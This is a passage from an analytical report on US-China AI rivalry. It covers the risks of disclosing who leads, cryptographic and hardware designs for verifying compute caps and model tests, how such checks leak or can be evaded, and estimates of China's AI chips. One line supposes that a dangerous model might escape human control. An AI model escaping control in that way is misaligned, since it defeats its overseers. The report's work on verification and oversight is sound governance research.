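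Washington would need a stronger threat to deter a government that thinks it is three months behind than one that thinks it is two years behind, because the first has more to gain by racing. Publishing the gap could also make a deal harder to sell at home, because everyone would see which country had agreed to stay second.

### Followers who are close enough to gamble

Closing the gap can make a race safer even without an agreement. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race in which states gain knowledge over time and choose whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. They find that the follower is most dangerous when it is strongly hostile to the leader and fairly capable, but still behind. Such a follower can win only by gambling, and the leader may then take more risks to stay ahead. If the follower catches up, the risk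 of disaster falls.

They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those running neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. But a runner who is somewhat behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win.

The simplified example above contains a mild version of this. At m = 2, level rivals are completely safe, but a follower that knows it is behind lowers its safety to 0.64, which creates all the risk in that row. At m = 3 and above, level rivals are the more dangerous pair. A government therefore could not judge whether disclosure was safe just from whether the gap was wide or narrow. Telling a hostile follower that it is slightly behind could prompt the gamble that Stafford and colleagues describe.

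In their model, making a technology safer can also raise the total risk if it leads states to use versions they would previously have considered too dangerous. This effect disappears once the technology is safe enough. The possibility gives states that plan to share safety knowledge a reason to also agree on limits to what they may deploy.

### What officials mean by openness

During 2026, American officials spoke more favourably about communicating with China, though mostly on accidents and misuse. In May, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). After that month's summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In his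 November speech, he said the new dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

These statements come close to the argument for openness, but none of them includes an offer to show China how far ahead the United States is. Bessent has been just as clear about wanting to stay ahead. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he told Axios that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing shared risks, including those from models whose weights companies keep private. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), which reported that statement, also notes that the administration had cited the race with China in flatly rejecting the industry's calls to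 slow down.

A government could claim to be leading whether or not it was true, so such a claim is not the kind of openness these models describe. Chinese officials would need evidence before they could rely on it, and the September terms give them no way to check.

China has made its own demand for openness about how the United States supervises its companies. In August, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said Washington must prove that American AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before the two sides can have "substantive" talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. The account often signals official thinking. Washington could meet much of this demand by showing how its auditors work, without telling Beijing how good any company's models are.

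## The view that a check can prove compliance and hide the rest

If a state could prove that it was keeping an agreement and reveal nothing else, it would matter much less whether rivals are safer knowing how far apart they are or guessing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, "while giving away nothing about the model's weights or data". This claim does not cover a state's standing relative to its rivals. Most designs for selective disclosure aim to protect weights, data and code, and a design can do that well but still show a rival how many chips a state has or how good its models are.

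### From a training record to a single word

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP and a developer wants to show that a run stayed below the cap.

1. During the run, the developer keeps a record of the code, data, settings and intermediate copies of the model. A program turns the record into a hash, a short string of characters that works as a digital fingerprint. The same record always produces the same hash, and changing one character of the record produces a completely different one.
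2. The developer publishes the hash. This is a commitment, meaning that it fixes the contents of the record without revealing them, because nobody can work backwards from the hash.
3. Later, the developer sends the encrypted record to a computer that both governments trust. The computer hashes the record again to confirm that it is the same one, repeats random segments of the training to confirm that it is genuine, and adds up the operations.
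4. The computer outputs "compliant" or "not compliant" and deletes the record.

The rival receives one word and a string of characters it can't interpret. Nuclear inspectors have tried a similar approach with warheads.

A commitment to a figure that reveals a state's standing, such as its chip total, needs an extra precaution because the figure is easy to guess, unlike billions of weights. A laptop could hash every whole number up to ten million in seconds and see which one matched the commitment. The standard solution is to attach a long random number to the total before hashing it.

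### Finding a computer that both sides trust

The third step is the hardest, because rivals rarely trust the same computer. One way round this is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one for testing AI models. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The auditor chooses the test passages only after the developer has committed to the model's weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model and returns the score, with a proof that the committed model produced it.

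Liang and colleagues tested separate parts of the procedure and used the results to calculate how long it would take to produce and check a proof for one passage of a few hundred words. Producing the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it would take less than half a second. The commitment takes longer, roughly 130 seconds per billion parameters on one chip, or about a day and a half for a model with a trillion parameters, but it only has to be made once.

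Proving how someone trained a model is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 882 seconds to prove each training step of a network with only 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. For now, zero-knowledge proofs could support a rule about how a model behaves, but not a cap on training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the researcher Yonadav Shavit also thought them too inefficient for verifying training and proposed that the two sides agree on a neutral cluster of computers instead.

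Another option is confidential computing, which runs a program in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a chip where even the machine's owner can't see the data. The chip also issues a signed statement of which program it ran. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a model and a set of tests go into an enclave, and a single combined result comes out, tied to the hashes of both.

Nvidia documents confidential computing for its H100 and B200 chips, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four AI vendors offered it to their API customers. Security is a more serious problem, because the state under inspection usually owns the chips. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the H100 generation's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

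The two sides could instead build, inspect and guard a data centre together, so that both trusted it and neither could take data out. The scheme that Harack and colleagues developed at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative combines such a centre, in neutral territory, with commitments from each state's own data centres. Enclaves or network devices in the Prover's data centres produce a steady stream of hashes. The Prover later sends the matching records, encrypted, to the neutral centre, which runs the Verifier's tests on them. Both sides can examine the machinery, but the Prover's models and the Verifier's test questions stay secret.

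Harack and colleagues think engineers could build the network devices in as little as several months, but new features inside chips would take years to reach enough data centres. They warn that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be safe from a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. The neutral centre would need better protection than any civilian centre has, because it would handle both rivals' most valuable secrets.

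Their scheme also includes a way to monitor hardware without locating it. Both sides inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container, seal it, and switch on sensors that would detect tampering. The Prover then moves the container wherever it likes and routes its signals so that the Verifier can't trace them. This could suit armed forces that worry about missile strikes. But the sensor readings might reveal the location, and a container with broken chips might have to return for another inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea "highly speculative". It also does little to hide a state's standing, because the Verifier sees exactly which chips are in each container before it leaves.

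### Watching the chips from outside

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the traffic. The Verifier later picks hashes at random, and the Prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Simple optical splitters let each side see what the other's equipment is sending, so neither has to trust a processor the other made.

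If a fraction p of the records is false and the Verifier checks k of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. That chance doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic, so the Verifier can be confident about a site without knowing how busy it is. The Verifier might still learn this by counting the hashes, unless the device sends them at a constant rate.

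Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They haven't built one yet, and it would reveal nothing about chips in an undeclared data centre. The check also requires the secure facility to reproduce an AI model's output almost exactly, which is still difficult.

Power sensors are further along, but have been tested only on a very small scale. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the chip training and running 17 models and doing 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, running a model and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The sensor needs physical access to the chip, and probably continuous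 monitoring on site.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the method described earlier, which compares a chip's power use with a recording of permitted work and flags anything that doesn't match. The method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows were flagged, and it produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

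Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The method also depends on a complete recording of permitted work on the operator's own hardware, and inspectors would have to supervise the recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

False alarms threaten secrecy because the Verifier will want to look more closely at each one. At Kimpson's rate, a site with 100,000 chips and a sensor on each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The Verifier could probably ignore most of them, since a large training run would set off thousands of sensors at once. But neither experiment tested more than one chip. Both used an H200 hosted by the engineering firm Amodo, so the agreement between their results is weak evidence about other hardware.

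Larger pilots were under way in the summer of 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of the firm's own system on a rack of H200s. The system combines network taps with software that repeats declared work. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded red team, whose job is to find weaknesses, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The post gives no costs or error rates for either pilot.

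### How ready the designs are

Baker and colleagues compare the six layers of verification listed earlier, three of which are technical. They think security features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but states might have to replace insecure chips and would have to trust the suppliers. Engineers could add some taps and sensors to chips already in use. The sensors would work with partial re-running, in which a secure cluster repeats samples of the declared work.

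A whistleblower programme is a form of selective disclosure, because the staff of an honest state have nothing to report, so the rival learns nothing about its chips or models. However, a lack of reports proves little if only a few loyal people know about a violation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers, alongside audit trails that are hard to falsify and hardware that can confirm what developers did.

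*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspectors' audits would presumably count as oversight, zero-knowledge proofs as proof, and taps and sensors as infrastructure. Shih and colleagues also discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They say the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

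| Design | Evidence so far | Main obstacle | What a rival may still learn about the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model test | Timings of its parts, for models of up to 13 billion parameters | Far too slow for proving training | The model's size and, in the current design, its score |
| Secure enclaves in chips | Available in some Nvidia chips | Doubtful security against a state that owns the chips | Test results, and how many chips take part |
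| Network taps | A detailed design and a pilot on one rack | Exact re-running of AI work | The number of sites, and perhaps how busy they are |
| Power sensors with partial re-running | Sensor tests on one chip | No test on a large cluster | Roughly how much computing each site does |
| Neutral data centre | A proposal | Security better than any civilian site has | How often a state submits work for checking |
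| Sealed containers | A speculative proposal | Repairs, and clues to the location | The exact number of chips in each container |

Schemes that also give other governments a say in each training run are even less advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has prototyped a system that requires several parties to approve a run cryptographically.

### Whether a chip total can stay secret

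A safeguard that protects a model's weights can still reveal the total number of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the design of AI models, and even their weights, from physical signals. Harack and colleagues think averaging power readings would prevent this, because averages don't contain enough detail, but that a rival could still use the averages to estimate accurately how much computing a site had done.

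A trusted computer could in principle also hide the total amount of computing a state has done. Suppose a state has 20 data centres. Each sends its encrypted chip count and power record to the neutral centre, where a program works out how much computing the chips did and subtracts the declared work. The program outputs only "accounted for" or "not accounted for", so the rival never sees the total.

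However, someone has to check the counts that go into the sum. If the rival's inspectors visited five of the 20 sites, chosen at random, and found 60,000 chips, they could estimate that the state had about 240,000 in all. Taps and sensors have a similar drawback, because the Verifier's engineers would have to examine every device and would therefore know how many there were and roughly how many chips those devices covered.

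Ruling out secret sites is harder, because a program can't add up chips that nobody declared. Harack and colleagues suggest a partial solution for checking information about electricity grids, which a Verifier could use to look for hidden data centres. The Prover would give the trusted computer its own description of the grid, the Verifier would give it estimates from satellites and spies, and the computer would test whether the two were consistent. The same method, applied directly to data centres, would let the Verifier submit a list of, say, 30 suspected sites and learn only whether the Prover had declared them all.

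Harack and colleagues warn that a Verifier could design its queries to learn more than it should. If it submitted the 30 sites one at a time, it would learn which were declared data centres. The Prover might also discover how much the Verifier's spies knew. The two sides could reduce both risks by allowing only one list a year, but a secret site built just after one check could then operate for almost a year before the next.

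A state can therefore keep its chip total secret from a rival only if the rival doesn't count the chips. A rule that applies to a single model, such as a test before release, largely avoids this problem because nobody needs to know what the state's other chips are doing.

### What yes-or-no answers add up to

In the earlier example, the answer "below 10^27 FLOP" gave a state about 0.6 bits of information about its rival, while a register gave about 5 bits. Several such answers together could reveal as much as the register. The table again assumes that the rival's largest run is between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, with each tenfold step equally likely, and that each new threshold halves the remaining range.

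| Number of answers | Highest possible value divided by lowest |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 |

After five answers, the state would know the size of its rival's largest run to within about 11%, almost as accurately as if it had seen the register.

No government would let a rival choose a new threshold every time, but a treaty might contain more than one. If runs above 10^26 FLOP required extra safety tests and runs above 10^27 were illegal, each state would learn which of the three ranges its rival was in, or about 1.6 bits of information.

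Repeating a question can reveal how many months separate two states, even if the threshold never changes. If one state first reports a run above 10^26 FLOP in March and the other does so in September, both know that they reached that size six months apart. This is more direct evidence of a lead than a chip count, which a rival can convert into months only by assuming a growth rate.

A rival could also count the checks. If every run needs its own certificate, the number of certificates shows how often a laboratory trains large models, even if the answer is always "compliant". A state could avoid this by giving one answer every six months, covering all runs since the last one. But the Verifier would then learn of a violation up to six months late, and wouldn't know which run had broken the rule.

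### Whether a test can return "safe" without a score

It is technically possible to report that a model passed a test without giving its score. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* publishes whatever result the audit program produces, so governments could agree on a program that outputs only "pass" or "fail". In Liang and colleagues' design, the auditor accepts any score within an agreed range but also learns the score. Cryptographers know how to prove that a number lies in a range without revealing the number, so a later version could hide the score. The auditor would probably still need to know the model's architecture, which includes its size.

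How much a check reveals depends on the rule. If a treaty bans models that can help someone build a biological weapon, a pass puts an upper limit on one ability, and a failure shows that the state has a very capable model. If the treaty only requires models to refuse such requests, a weak model and a powerful one with good safeguards can both pass. The second rule reveals much less about who is ahead, but it doesn't limit what a model could do without its safeguards.

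A Verifier could also use a safety test to measure a rival's progress. The Verifier has good reason to keep the questions secret, since the Prover could otherwise train a model to pass them. But then the Prover can't be sure the questions are about safety, and some might be so hard that only an extremely advanced model could answer them. A pass-or-fail result limits the leak to one bit per test, but seven tests with different pass marks would be enough to work out a score from 0 to 100. Harack and colleagues recommend that both sides be able to inspect the testing system while the questions stay secret. The treaty could also fix the pass marks and limit the number of tests.

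Failed tests are especially revealing. If a developer had to fix a risky model and test it again, as in the rule described earlier, a rival that saw a failure in March and a pass in June would know that the developer's state already had a very capable model in March. Developers could hide this by testing in private and publishing only the final pass. But then nobody outside would know about the dangerous model while someone might steal it or it might escape human control.

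Even a test run in a perfectly secure enclave may not establish that a model is safe. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify.

### Ranges, high limits and delays

States could also agree to give each other less precise or less recent information. In the first example, the two states had 1,000,000 and 400,000 chips. If the first reported only that it had between 600,000 and 1.2 million, the second would know that it was behind by a factor of between 1.5 and 3, instead of exactly 2.5. With training runs growing fourfold a year, that would put it between three and a half and nine and a half months behind, instead of about eight.

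The second state would lose a way to catch cheating. Suppose it estimated from satellite data that the first state had a million chips. If the first state had declared exactly 700,000, the second would demand an explanation. But if the first state had declared only the range, which includes both numbers, the second would have no grounds to object, even though 300,000 missing chips would be enough to break the limit in that example.

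Setting the limit far above what either side can do would also hide the gap. In the earlier example, a state with 100,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and its rival less than a third of that. Neither would learn much from hearing that the other was below 10^28 FLOP. But if the larger state's capacity quadrupled every year, it would take two and a half years to reach that limit, and the treaty wouldn't restrain anyone until then. Once either state got close to the limit, the answers would start to reveal who was ahead.

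Delay protects secrets that lose their value quickly. If a state's compute grows fourfold a year, six-month-old figures show only half of what it has now. A rival that knows the usual growth rate can correct for this, so delay mainly hides unexpected jumps. Delay also gives a cheating state time to finish. If records are released after six months, a forbidden 90-day training run would end three months before its first records came out. Harack and colleagues note that a Verifier generally wants short delays and a Prover may want long ones. A trusted computer could partly satisfy both by checking the records immediately and releasing any details later. The Prover couldn't rewrite the records in the meantime, because it would already have published their hashes.

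These remedies would weaken detection less if an independent agency held the exact figures and gave governments only a range. But the agency wouldn't have the governments' satellites and spies, and a government that shared its intelligence with the agency might expose its sources. Harack and colleagues suggest that several neutral data centres in different countries could provide independent checks on important activities. If the agency checked chip counts this way, a compromised centre would be less likely to cause it to miss a violation, but each added centre would be another place the total could leak from.

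## The view that AI standing is already visible, and how far that is true

Hiding a chip total is worthwhile only if rivals don't already know it. Harack and colleagues describe a hypothetical extreme in which a state's spies have already found out everything that a check might accidentally expose. The check would then involve no trade-off between transparency and security, because "there is nothing more to reveal".

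In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues came close to saying that AI standing is already visible in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but only for the industry's general technical metrics. They think most leading AI companies in the United States and China already understand these metrics, so publishing them would be unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. They make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

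The same recommendations include having American intelligence agencies put more effort into finding out what Chinese AI companies are doing, which would be odd advice if the gap were well known. The two positions are still compatible, because an engineer in Shenzhen may know how companies usually train a frontier model without knowing how good OpenAI's next one is, and an official in Washington may know neither.

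How much a check reveals depends on what the rival already knew. The chip register in the earlier example gave the rival about 5 bits. It would have given only about 1.8 bits if the rival had already known that the total lay in a range whose top was twice its bottom.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI data centres, notes that the chillers are too large to hide easily. Epoch AI's analysts search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Anyone can buy these images for between $15 and several hundred dollars a square kilometre, according to the Federation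 of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the general formulas, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has a dated record of each building. The estimate goes roughly like this:

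1. The campus has three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye ignored the northern group, because it has too few cooling towers for AI chips. That left four buildings.
2. They counted the cooling units on these four and estimated from the size and type of each unit how much heat it could remove. After an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies, this gave 286 megawatts (MW) of power for computers.
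3. They looked for signs of use. Spinning fans leave coloured ghosts in a satellite image, and three of the four buildings had them by August 2026.
4. According to a published figure, about 76% of the server racks in the area were occupied. Applying this to the three working buildings gave 170 MW.
5. The images can't show the chips themselves, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. At an average of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, 170 MW is enough for about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
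6. A 910C does about 0.76 times as much work as an H100. The campus therefore has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, and the power estimate accounts for only part of the spread. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google site in Omaha, its model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size.

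Most of the remaining uncertainty is about which chips are inside and how full the building is. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site's first building had 40,000 H100-equivalents when it opened in 2024, and that the third, with the same 79 MW of power, added 111,000 in 2026 because its chips were newer. An analyst who measured the power correctly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could therefore misjudge a building's computing capacity by a factor of nearly three. This partly supports the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their objection, replies that the images are still good enough to check construction and roughly estimate a site's capacity.

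American sites are easier to study than Chinese ones. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Chinese local governments publish some filings too, including one in September on the fourth Horinger building, but much less is available about future projects. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated their figures for China's existing AI compute as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned sites. Beijing can probably forecast American construction two years ahead more accurately than Washington can forecast Chinese construction.

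Company announcements fill some of the gaps, but they need checking. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with what the companies had announced, and found inconsistencies at both.

### How many chips China has

Adding up known sites doesn't produce a national total. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a possible range of 30% to 79%. To estimate national totals, analysts start instead with company accounts, chip sales and customs records.

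Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* uses sales to estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace where chips ended up. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

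China's domestic production of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false or exaggerated allegations and undiscovered cases gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by what each probably sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6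 million. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Trade records provide a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some of these may be the same chips that appear in the indictments.

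*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published in December, gave a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China. At about a kilowatt per H100, that would be 1.5 million H100s. This is close to the top of Epoch AI's range, but it may include chips that arrived during 2026.

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is an unrealistic ceiling, roughly what would be left if American AI developers were the only other customers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a *South China Morning Post* report, gives about 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

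The table below combines these sources. It assumes that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply, and that the United States had 72% of them, or about 16 million. The last column converts the ratio between the two countries into time, using the growth rate for the world's AI compute, 3.3 times a year, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

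| Chips counted | China's total, in H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Lag behind the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 million | 5% | 26 months |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.9 million (1.5 to 2.8 million) | 9% (7% to 13%) | 21 months (17 to 24) |
| The same, plus the lowest estimate of rented chips | 2.5 million | 12% | 18 months |
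| The same, plus the highest estimate of rented chips | 10.9 million | 49% | 4 months |

Smuggling attracts most of the attention, but for the size of the gap it hardly matters whether the true figure is 290,000 or 1.6 million. Rented chips matter much more. (The table also flatters the United States slightly, because it doesn't subtract the chips that American companies rent to Chinese ones.)

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests that the low estimates of rented compute are more accurate. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented chips, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated that China's AI companies would need 2.8 million for everything they do. Neither had seen the other's result, but the second analyst concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

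### How far behind the models are

Outsiders can measure the gap between countries' released models by comparing when each country's best model reached the same test scores. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Governments run their own tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost all of them. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. The Center could do this without China's help because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. The weights of most leading American models are private, so Chinese testers can't examine those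 models as closely, but they can still use them and measure how they perform.

Seven months is only a third of the 21-month lag in compute. There are several possible reasons. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, Chinese companies can learn from American publications and American models' answers, and Chinese engineers may have found ways to get more out of each chip. Public evidence can't show how much each contributes, so it can't show whether the seven-month lag will shrink or grow.

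Commentators with the same public evidence still disagree about who is ahead and by how much. In April 2026, after a reporting trip to four Chinese cities, Mallaby (2026) argued in *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* that the race was already a dead heat. *America First* argues that only one country can produce a frontier model. Some of this disagreement is about wording, since a country seven months behind could be described either way. But a government deciding whether to sign an agreement would get opposite advice from the two.

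Release dates can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies hold a new model for four months before releasing it and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. If the Chinese model came out seven months after the American one, it would have been finished ten months after it. If American companies began to hold models for longer, China would appear to be catching up even if nothing else had changed.

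### OpenAI's published loss record

Companies sometimes publish information that satellites can't collect. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which includes a record of its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. A lower loss usually means a more capable model.

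METR, which evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, would have suggested a slowdown. A Chinese analyst who relied on those laws would therefore have been wrong about OpenAI's progress for most of 2026, even if they had counted its chips accurately.

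This counts against the idea that both sides already know the industry's general metrics. Loss is one of the most basic of those metrics, yet outsiders missed a large change in it for months. From what OpenAI revealed, a rival can see how fast the line is falling, but it can't place its own models on the same line because it doesn't have OpenAI's code to test them on. The record also doesn't indicate what caused the improvement.

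Leaks have revealed information about other developers' chips and methods. In August 2026, a transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes him as unusually specific about the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems. A month later, TechNode (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia and use them to serve customers rather than for training. To learn this through official channels, an American analyst would have needed inspections.

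But a government can't count on leaks, and neither a company's own figures nor an anonymous account is proof. Tech Buzz China also asked whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, as it claimed. Companies have an interest in publishing good results and keeping quiet about bad ones, so a rival that relied on voluntary disclosure would tend to overestimate those companies.

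### What stays out of sight

The TechNode report is valuable because it describes what the chips are for, which outsiders can rarely find out. Harack and colleagues explain that almost any AI chip can do almost any AI computation, so even an exact chip count wouldn't show how the chips are used. They allow for one exception. If developers turned out to be unable to spread a training run over several sites, a single enormous data centre would be a strong sign that its owner was building an enormous model.

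It may be unclear even who owns and uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. This makes it hard to tell how far ahead any company is. It also makes military work hard to spot, since an army could rent part of a commercial data centre. No public estimate of Chinese or American compute gives a separate figure for the armed forces.

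Unreleased models and new methods are even better hidden, sometimes from a company's own government. Fist and colleagues write that much of the best information about AI progress stays inside the companies. They support parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Chinese government is unlikely to already have all of this information if the US government needs a law to get it from American companies.

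Spies may know more than the public does, but Harack and colleagues warn that what spies find may not be reliable, mutual or politically useful. Security practices change, so a source may stop working. One side may see much more than the other. And a government often can't openly use what its spies find, because doing so could expose how they found it.

This last problem weakens the argument that there is nothing more to reveal, even where that is true. Suppose American spies already knew China's exact chip total. China would give nothing away by declaring it, but Chinese officials wouldn't know that, and the Americans couldn't tell them without putting their sources at risk. China would therefore refuse the register to keep the total secret.

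### Withdrawing from the TOP500

Governments and companies can also make their standing harder to see, as China did with its supercomputers. The TOP500 list ranks the world's most powerful supercomputers twice a year, using results that owners submit from a standard test. The number of Chinese machines on the list fell from more than 200 in 2019 to 47 in June 2025, largely because China had stopped submitting its newest ones.

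The missing entries included the most important ones. In 2021 reports emerged that China had two machines capable of 10^18 operations a second. The following year an American machine, Frontier, became the first on the list to reach that speed, and neither Chinese machine appeared. The United States had placed several Chinese supercomputing centres under export restrictions in April 2021, and the usual explanation for their absence is that Chinese officials didn't want to provoke further restrictions.

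The secrecy was incomplete because scientists want credit for their work. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum computer on one of the two machines, and its paper described the hardware. Outsiders lost the official measurement but still knew that the machine existed and roughly how fast it was. We can also infer little about AI from the withdrawal, since most AI companies, including American ones, never entered their data centres in the ranking.

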